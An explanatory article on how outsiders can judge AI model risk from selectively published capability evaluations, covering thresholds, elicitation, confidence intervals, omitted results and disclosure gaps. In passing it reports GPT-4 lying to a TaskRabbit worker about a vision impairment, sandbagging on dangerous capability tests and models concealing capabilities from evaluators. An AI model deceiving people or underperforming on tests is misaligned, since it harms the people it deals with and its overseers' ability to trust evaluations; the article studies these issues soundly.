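# Judging the risk of an AI model from selectively published capability tests

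## What are capability evaluations, and how much of them does an outsider see?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during training and before release. They publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which comes out with the new model. Governments, customers and researchers use these reports to judge how dangerous a model is.

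The developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish. Outsiders therefore see only part of the testing, and to judge the risk they have to draw conclusions about the whole from that part. This takes some knowledge of how test results are produced and a little probability theory.

### Two tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice virology questions, with images included. A high score is worrying because practical laboratory problems stop many people who lack training, and a model that can solve those problems removes that obstacle. Human experts average 0.221 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Mythos 5.1, a large language model that the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

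Anthropic built a test of cyberattack ability with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. The model receives crashes from an outdated version of the browser, each caused by a programming error. It has to turn one of them into an exploit, a working attack that makes the browser's engine run the attacker's code. To prove success, the model must read a secret and copy it elsewhere on the machine. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

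Developers also use methods that depend on people. In red teaming, experts try by hand to get dangerous help out of a model. In an uplift trial, the developer measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

### Thresholds

Test scores matter to developers largely because of thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against model theft. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve companies with published safety policies for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

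Companies mostly write their thresholds in words. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Neither definition includes a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores mean it has reached the threshold.

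For CB-1, Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test on Mythos 5.1 and set a mark of "notable" capability for each. On the virology questions, the model scored more than twice the expert average. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the mark of 0.80. In the third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, and it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Someone who saw only the DNA result would think the model fairly harmless, the opposite of what the virology score alone would suggest. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1 and applied the safeguards anyway, as it had for earlier models. So a company can treat a model as over a threshold without having established that it is.

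### One result, from test to print

The Firefox figure of 245 out of 250 is the end of a chain of choices, and most published figures have a similar history.

Anthropic first had to choose which version of the model to test. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at several points in training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The finished model can also come in several configurations. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, with strict safeguards for the general public, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones for vetted users. It ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. On Fable 5.1, the safeguards would have passed the requests to an older, weaker model, and the score would have been close to that model's.

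A test's setting is everything about it that the tester can vary, including the software around the model, the safeguards and the scoring rule. In this test, the model worked on the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the protective layers that surround it in the real product. Each prompt contained instructions to start from one of 50 categories of crash.

The setting includes elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. In ExploitBench, another of the cyber tests in Anthropic's card, testers gave Mythos 5.1 a single uninterrupted attempt at each task. In a separate condition, whenever the model gave up early, an automatic message told it to keep trying. The same model completed an average of 11.80 out of 16 steps in the first condition and 12.61 in the second.

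A run is one execution of a test on one version of a model in one setting. Language models can produce different output each time, so testers repeat their runs. Anthropic did five runs for each of the 50 crash categories, 250 in total.

Each attempt scored 1 for a full exploit, 0.5 for partial control of the program and 0 for no progress. Anthropic reported the share of attempts that reached a full exploit, which was 98.0% for Mythos 5.1, 88.4% for its predecessor Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5, another recent model. For the two older models, it also reported the share scoring at least 0.5, which was 90.0% for Mythos 5 and 87.2% for Opus 5. Both measures are correct, but the gap between those two models is 36 percentage points on the first and 2.8 on the second.

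The last choice was whether to publish the result, and Anthropic published this one. It had dropped an older cyber test from the card because models now score near the maximum on it, and for a similar reason it did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1. Both decisions are sensible, and Anthropic disclosed and explained them. In general, though, readers may never learn of a result that a developer decides not to publish.

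### How the choices multiply

Suppose a developer evaluates 5 versions of a model on 10 tests, in 4 settings each, with 5 runs per combination. That makes 5 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 results. The model report might include 12 scores. If each score is an average over 5 runs, the report covers 60 results and leaves out the other 940.

These numbers are invented, but the number of runs in real tests grows in the same way. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks the model to predict whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts under each of five conditions, or 40 runs. ExploitBench took 410 runs, because each of its 41 security flaws was attempted five times with the message to keep trying and five times without it. Anthropic reduced the 410 runs to three measures.

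Outsiders seldom know the denominator, which is the number of tests, runs and settings that a developer tried. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The general capabilities chapter of the public card has headings for roughly forty. The two counts may not use the same unit, and many of the 212 probably have little to do with weapons or hacking, so the comparison indicates only roughly how much testing can lie behind a published card.

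A short list of figures can be an honest account of a large amount of work. An average over all runs, for example, leaves out little that matters. The problem is selective reporting, where the choice of what to publish depends on what the results show. Twelve figures that the developer chose in advance are very different evidence from twelve that it picked afterwards from 200 combinations, but the two lists look the same on the page.

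### Ruling in and ruling out

In capability evaluations, a positive result is one that shows the model has the dangerous capability, whether or not the developer wanted that result. The 245 Firefox exploits are an example. A negative result is one in which the dangerous capability did not appear, as with the nine pathogens for which Mythos 5.1 did not meet every criterion of the DNA test.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts and tools used in that test. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two rated it as comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist and a third rated it 0. Given the two high ratings, the 0 offers little reassurance.

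Passing a test is also weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because the test measures only a stand-in for the dangerous ability. A positive result on the virology test shows that the model can answer virology questions, but does not show that it can guide a beginner through the months of laboratory work needed to make a weapon.

Evaluators ask whether each test could rule a capability in, rule it out, or do neither. Rule-in evidence gives high confidence that a capability of concern is present, and rule-out evidence gives high confidence that it is absent. Which kind a test can provide depends mostly on its difficulty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for model reports, gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting where science undergraduates score 60%. The test is much easier than real laboratory work,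 so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert ability, and a low score is rule-out evidence. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for further testing. Success on a very hard and realistic test is strong evidence of the ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it is absent.

How well a test can rule out a capability depends heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out what a model can do. If they used weak prompts or left the safeguards on, a low score may reflect how they tested more than what the model can do. Developers know this, and METR found that seven of the twelve companies had said they intended to elicit the full capabilities of their models.

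In the summer of 2026, the two standards of proof gave different results at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its highest threshold for cyber capability, called Critical, describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model named Astra. This left open whether Astra had the capability, which is awkward for a safety policy that has to decide one way or the other. After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.

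### A little probability

Two tools cover most of what a reader needs.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a measured figure. If a model succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, its measured success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. If it succeeds in 40 of 200 runs, the measured rate is the same, but the larger number of runs narrows the interval to about 15% to 26%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

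For the 245 exploits in 250 attempts, the standard calculation gives an interval from about 95% to 99%. It assumes that the attempts are independent, but they probably are not quite, because groups of five start from the same category of crash. The interval should therefore be somewhat wider. More importantly, any such interval accounts only for luck within the runs that the tester counted, not for runs that the developer never counted or settings that it never tried.

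The other tool is Bayes' rule, a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. The prior is the probability a reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 models have a certain dangerous capability. A test detects it in 16 of those 20, but also gives a false alarm for 8 of the 80 models that lack it.

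| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Lacks the capability | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A model picked at random from these 100 has a 20% prior probability of having the capability. If its result is positive, it is one of the 24 models in the first column, of which 16 have the capability, so the posterior probability is 16/24, or about 67%. If its result is negative, it is one of the other 76, of which 4 have the capability, so the posterior is 4/76, or about 5%.

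If the testers are worse at elicitation and detect the capability in only 10 of the 20 models that have it, a negative result leaves 10 dangerous models among 82, and the posterior is about 12%. The published line would be the same in both cases, "the model did not show the capability", but the remaining risk has more than doubled. A reader who does not know how hard the testers tried cannot tell which figure applies.

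The table also assumes that the reader would have seen the result whether it was positive or negative. If a developer might have withheld a positive result, the lack of a published result is also evidence, and the reader needs to update on it separately.

### Why outsiders depend on the published record

For most purposes, outsiders cannot check a model's capabilities by testing it themselves. A member of the public who tried the Firefox test on Fable 5.1 would run into its safeguards, and an older model would do much of the work in its place. The helpful-only versions stay inside the company, as do many of the tests. For example, one measure of research ability in Anthropic's card uses the company's own code, logs and internal messages. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed model report may not allow others to repeat the tests, because the model version, the software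 around it or the questions may be private.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because full details of a biological weapons test could help someone build the weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold such details from the public but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which can then vouch for them in the report.

A few outside organisations get access to models before release, usually with restrictions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including the 212 scores, but also ran a few tests of its own and used another source that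 it could not disclose.

Everyone else has less information. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but a regulator reading such a document still relies on tests that the developer designed and ran. A hospital choosing a model for its staff, a researcher comparing companies and a citizen wondering whether to worry all start from the same few published pages.

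## What can be left out, and in which direction does each omission mislead?

An omission misleads when readers would estimate the risk differently if they had the full record. Developers can leave out anything from a whole model to the spread around one average, and readers may overestimate or underestimate the risk as a result. The table lists omissions from largest to smallest, ending with late publication, which only delays a report. The motives listed are possible explanations, and one omission can have several.

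| What is missing | A plausible motive | Effect on the apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any report on a model | Saving work on a model that the developer considers minor | Lower, if readers take silence as good news |
| A whole risk area | No staff or tests for it, or an unwelcome result | Lower |
| A single test | Dropping the result that fits the message least | Lower if the missing result is positive, higher if it is negative |
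| Results for the released model version | Testing early to meet a release date | Lower if the tested version was weaker, higher if it lacked the product's safeguards |
| Results from other test settings, or details of the setting used | Showing the product as customers get it, or telling a striking story | Lower if the tests ran only with safeguards on, higher if readers do not learn how much the testers helped |
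| Some of the runs | Showing the most impressive or the most reassuring attempt | Higher if only the best runs appear, lower if only the worst do |
| Results under another scoring rule | Presenting one clear figure | Either |
| The spread around an average | Keeping the report short | Either |
| The report, until after release | Launching sooner | Lower until the report appears |

### Examples

In April 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card. According to AllSides (2025), a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most advanced. That may be a fair reason, but OpenAI also said that the new models beat some of its existing ones at programming, a skill close to the one that cyber tests measure, so readers could not conclude from the missing card that there was nothing to report.

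Omitting a whole risk area distorts comparisons between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a table of the tests that seven developers had reported. For biology and chemistry, it lists more than ten evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and "None" for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Readers cannot tell from the table whether DeepSeek ran no tests or ran some and did not publish the results. A reader who counts alarming findings would rank Claude 4 Opus as more dangerous than R1 because Anthropic tested for these risks and published the results.

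Developers can easily drop individual tests because they have so many to choose from. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it published scores on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for a competing model. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, suspects that GPT-4o did worse on the other four, though he has no proof. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks because they measure general ability, but a developer that wanted to look safe would drop high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

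Whether readers can allow for a difference between the tested and released versions of a model depends largely on whether the developer mentions it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", so readers can allow for a small gap. The gap was larger for OpenAI's o1. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who explained that the company had run its dangerous capability tests on an earlier version, which followed instructions less well than the released one. The employee attributed this to the pace of progress, which forces the company to write such cards more often, and added that the tests were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off their abilities. A weaker version is a poor choice for that purpose, since its failures reveal little about the stronger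 released model.

Leaving out some test settings usually makes a model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that only include results from models with safeguards on. These models look less dangerous than they will be once users get around the safeguards.

The best-known case of an omission that made a model look more dangerous concerns GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In a widely repeated story, the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this story with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The testers had told the model to hire a human and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. When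 it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. OpenAI left all of this out of the system card. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight, so the story is still some evidence that it can deceive, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could think up and carry out such a plan alone.

Chan's example of a scoring choice is OpenAI's test of whether access to GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Experts did better with the model at all five stages and students at three. According to Chan, the combined effect was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions and made the threshold for significance five times stricter, as statisticians do when they test several unrelated hypotheses.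 No stage met the stricter threshold, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. The correction is standard, but the five stages are parts of one task, so Chan's analysis is better for judging whether GPT-4 helps with the whole task.

An average success rate published without its spread across tasks can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Suppose a model's published success rate on a set of hacking tasks is 10%. If it has a 10% chance at every task, an attacker who can try 20 times will succeed at any given task with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it always succeeds at one task in ten and never at the others, repeated attempts add nothing.

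When a developer publishes test results late, a model's first users lack evidence about its risk that the developer already has. OpenAI offered deep research, a tool that searches the web to answer complex questions, to Pro subscribers before it published the system card. In that card, *deep research*, OpenAI explains that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the Pro launch and did further testing before the wider release.

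### Looking capable and looking safe

A developer wants its model to look powerful to customers and investors but safe to regulators and the public. These aims can conflict when a single result affects both. For example, Anthropic's Firefox exploits suggest that Mythos 5.1 would be useful to a security team looking for weaknesses, and that it could also help a criminal find them.

The wish to look capable is easier to document because it shows in ordinary marketing. Chan found that OpenAI had compared GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, with models tested without such a prompt.

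Thresholds give developers an incentive to leave out evidence of dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds one may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, and near a threshold a single result can determine whether it has to. Anthropic published the pathogen score that put Mythos 5.1 just above its threshold, but a company in the same position could be tempted to leave such a score out.

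Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that AI developers have a vested interest in favourable audits and that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the more drastic possibility that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on dangerous capability tests, which researchers have shown is technically possible.

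The strongest evidence that companies act on such incentives comes from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients were exposed to heart risks, and Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. These cases show that companies sometimes hide dangers, but not how often AI developers do. OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, which was inconvenient for the company. This counts in its favour, but it cannot show whether OpenAI withheld other unwelcome results, because outsiders see only those a company decides to disclose.

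### Details that could help an attacker

Some findings are dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to plan the release of a pathogen could serve as instructions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that even the methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Publication can also create an attention hazard by pointing a malicious person to an option they had not considered.

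For biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) that developers publish the research question, the general field, an outline of the methods and, usually, high-level findings. But it warns that a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or a weakness in the model that attackers could exploit. It accepts that how widely developers share some kinds of information may depend on the result.

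This exception is reasonable, but it can bias the public record. Readers can estimate the risk about as well as before if a developer withholds the steps of a laboratory procedure but still publishes the score. If developers withhold the finding itself, however, the most alarming results disappear and the reassuring ones stay. The public record would then make models look safer than they are, even if every developer followed the guidelines in good faith.

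Outside evaluators can make omissions less misleading by reviewing unpublished information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers should have only narrow rights to black out passages in evaluators' reports, and that evaluators should state whether the missing passages affect their conclusions. It also warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about what belongs in a public summary, which could delay publication or remove context. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval.

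### Is danger a selling point?

Some critics suspect that developers play up the danger of their models to advertise their power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars. He argues that they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify such prices, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous and then released it. Little happened after the release, except that people became more curious about the company.

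OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same complaint when Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected companies. He accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. As a competitor, Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, and he himself warned in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues instead that the warnings help to keep regulators away and leave the companies in control.

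In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they are sincere. He writes that if they believe their products could cause enormous harm, they should stop and try to stop their competitors too, and that if they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The main evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio, who quotes him, replies that a warning can be honest and still work as an advertisement. That is true, but it also means that a warning's commercial benefit is no evidence that it is false. Danger may not sell very well, either. Anthropic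 gave up sales, at least in the short run, when it restricted Mythos, and the television commercials Serazio describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies.

Most of this dispute concerns speeches and announcements, not test results. The TaskRabbit story is the critics' best example from a model report, because OpenAI left out details that made it less frightening. Quanta Magazine suggests, only as a guess, that such stories are the best advertising a company could get. The writer may just have wanted to keep that part of the card short. Either way, a reader should want to see the prompt before drawing conclusions from an anecdote like this one.

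### Failed attempts and useless tests

Leaving out a failed attempt to elicit a capability can make a model seem riskier than the full evidence suggests. In the earlier example of 100 models, weak elicitation left 10 dangerous models among the 82 with negative results, or about 12%. Suppose the testers then try a stronger method, such as extra training on similar tasks, which exposes 5 of those 10 models and gives no false alarms. A model that tests negative again now has a 5 in 77 chance of being dangerous, or about 6%. If its developer reported only the first test, readers would still put the chance at about 12%, roughly twice as high as it should be.

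Failed attempts also affect how to interpret positive results. If testers got a model to produce a working attack only with their fortieth method, the model clearly has the capability, but a less patient or less skilled attacker might never elicit it.

Some omitted tests are uninformative. Suppose the scoring software has a fault and marks every answer wrong. Every model fails, so a failure leaves the probability at the 20% where it started. If the developer notices the fault and drops the test without saying so, readers won't know to ask whether the same software scored the other tests, and the remaining negative results will look more reassuring than they are.

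*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer could argue that its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, calls for the elicitation process to be documented and independently reviewed, and for transcripts of individual runs. These records would also show what the testers did not try. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after the system's release.

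### When the choice depends on the result

Many omissions have ordinary explanations, such as a lack of time or money or the wish to keep a report readable. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which covered matters such as privacy and environmental costs, found evidence of both ordinary and strategic reasons. Developers reported little on topics where bad findings could hurt their reputation or attract regulators, but they also cited too few research staff and a lack of meaningful tests. For chemical and biological tests, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that some gaps may come from practical constraints or from developers not considering the missing item important.

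A developer's explanation for leaving out results matters less than whether the choice depends on what the results show. Suppose a developer has 100 test results, of which 20 are positive. If it publishes ten at random, about two will be positive. A reader would then correctly estimate the share of positive results at 20%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 51%. If it instead publishes all 80 negative results but only 5 of the 20 positive ones, the reader sees 85 of the 100 results, but only 6% of those are positive. The standard 95% confidence interval is then about 3% to 13%, which excludes the true figure of 20%.

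Statisticians describe omission with a selection rule, the probability that a result is published, given what it shows. If that probability is 10% for every result, omission is random and only makes the estimate less precise. If it is 100% for negative results and 25% for positive ones, the published record is biased toward negative results. Selective omission should also make readers less certain, but the interval calculated from the published results is too narrow to reflect this. If 5 positive results were published and 15 results were missing, a reader who didn't know the selection rule would have to allow for 5 to 20 positives among the 100.

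A selection rule can depend on the result without any intent to deceive. Anthropic dropped a cyber test because the results showed it had become too easy, but it explained the decision, so readers can take it into account. Deadlines can also make selection depend on results. If a developer checks surprising positive results more carefully than negative ones, the positive results take longer to finish, and more of them will miss a fixed release date and be left out of the report.

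## How much of their testing do developers publish?

Outsiders rarely know how many tests a developer has run, so they cannot directly measure what share is published. Several groups have instead examined what is public, looking at how many released models come with any safety results, how much detail the results include and which risks are missing. All of them found large gaps, but the size of a gap depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

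### Models released without safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found a published safety result for 31 of these models, according to The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had a result by the day of launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

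The Arabic news site Arab 48 describes the method in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The researchers listed 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, then searched their model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a document only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding for a specific model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). General statements about testing did not count. DeepSeek, for example, states publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but this statement gives no results for any particular version.

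This definition is generous, because a score for toxic language counts as much as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Dangerous capability evaluations are even rarer. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that tests of cyber or biological capabilities appeared in only three documents, and that GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model, came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system).

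The definition is strict in another respect. Developers often release a model in several sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not count a result for the main model as covering the others. A company that releases a single model and publishes a safety result for it scores 100%, while a company that releases a similar model in eight sizes and publishes a result only for the largest scores 12.5%. Both did the same amount of testing, and readers can probably infer a good deal about the smaller models from the largest one's result. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against ranking companies by their percentages.

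The figure is also hard to compare with American practice, since the firm gave no equivalent count for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published model reports for some of their major launches, and their share would probably be higher. But it would be lower than a reader of those reports might guess. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for example, would count as three releases with no system card at launch.

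Chinese developers have little legal reason to publish, because the country's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A September 2026 national framework warns that models may deceive evaluators and conceal capabilities, but it sets no requirements based on what a model can do. This weak incentive makes it less likely that most of the 813 gaps come from selective reporting, since a company that publishes nothing about any of its models is not choosing between good and bad results. Selective reporting is more of a worry with companies that publish a few results, and with the few models for which results exist.

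Some results may also exist outside the developers' model cards and launch notes that SemiAnalysis searched. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

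### Details missing from published reports

A published report can still lack the information readers need to interpret a model's scores. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that serves as a checklist for finding such gaps in reports on chemical and biological benchmark tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and they developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

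| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in force and the methods used to draw out the capability |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
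| Comparison | 5 | How human experts did on the test |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion |

A report can meet a criterion fully, partly or not at all. If a developer leaves out a detail because it is sensitive, the report still gets credit when an independent body confirms that it checked the detail. The grade covers only the reporting, so a poor test with a full description would score well.

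In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

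Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic markers, and the comparison counts 23 in total. Sixteen were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 is a best case because it combines the highest grade each criterion received on any test in any report. No single test came close to that. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

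Two of the seven unmet criteria matter most for judging risk. One asks for a detailed account of elicitation, which readers need to judge how much a low score rules out. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold this information because it could help attackers or have commercial value.

Under the other criterion, developers should state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they decided this before testing. A developer that does not say what would have led it to a higher risk rating can later find a reason to discount almost any score. The companies partly meet this criterion. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each individual test. Reed and colleagues also wanted to see how the results combine, which matters whenever they are mixed, as in Anthropic's CB-1 tests of Mythos 5.1. They do not ask for binding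 rules, since a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they think it could still publish a list of results that would signal a higher risk than it expected.

None of the reports included an example question from a benchmark. One test in the Claude report consists of 33 private questions on biological weapons. Readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and the ability to plan would be much more worrying. Publishing one question, with the pathogen's name removed if necessary, would help a good deal.

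A developer can publish every score and still leave a model's risk hidden by omitting a comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model did somewhat better on each. The report gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added these from other publications, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Still, a reader of Google's report would have had little idea that the model performed at expert level. The o3 report had a similar problem, because it used an easier version of the virology test and so showed no improvement over an earlier model.

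The study covers only three reports from a few months of 2025 and only one type of test, excluding red teaming and uplift trials. Grading also involves judgment. The researchers' overall impression was that reports had become more detailed, but apparently nobody has repeated the comparison for 2026 models.

STREAM also has a limit that matters more for selective reporting. It grades only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could improve its grade by leaving a test out. The two o3 tests above together met 19 of 42 applicable criteria, or 45%. If OpenAI had left out the long-form questions, the remaining test would have scored 55%.

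### Missing risk areas

Comparisons between companies can reveal whole subjects that a developer has not reported on. The earlier comparison of Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek's R1 used a table of tests from July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a later edition of that table published in November, adds Alibaba to the original seven companies. It also covers different models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.

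The two editions show how a table's headings can hide gaps in testing. In July, the Future of Life Institute combined biology and chemistry in one row. Claude 4 Opus got a "Yes" there, but nearly all the evaluations listed were about biology. The more specific November edition notes that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which is to the company's credit, and that these tests did not cover chemical risk. A reader who saw only a "Yes" in a combined row might well have assumed that they did. Anthropic has since done some work on chemistry, including the expert ratings of Mythos 5.1.

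Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a broader assessment of companies' safety practices published in December, found that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight and that the others were far behind on basic transparency. By then, four of the leading developers had released new models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) that the index did not cover because it used evidence only up to 8 November 2025.

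For risks other than weapons and hacking, the largest survey is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which examined 186 reports developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental costs. Academics and non-profit organisations covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Reporting on chemical and biological risks may still have improved, because developers have publicly committed to test for weapons risks. They also use those results to judge whether a model has crossed their thresholds, whereas a poor result on environmental costs triggers no safeguard.

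Public results are also hard to gather because they are scattered across model reports, academic papers, leaderboards and company blogs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes an attempt to bring them together, which has so far collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models.

### Reports that come late

The number of models with a published result depends on when they are counted. Antipov reports that 16 of the Chinese models in the SemiAnalysis review got their safety results only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Another nine had results at launch. Antipov does not say when results for the remaining six appeared.

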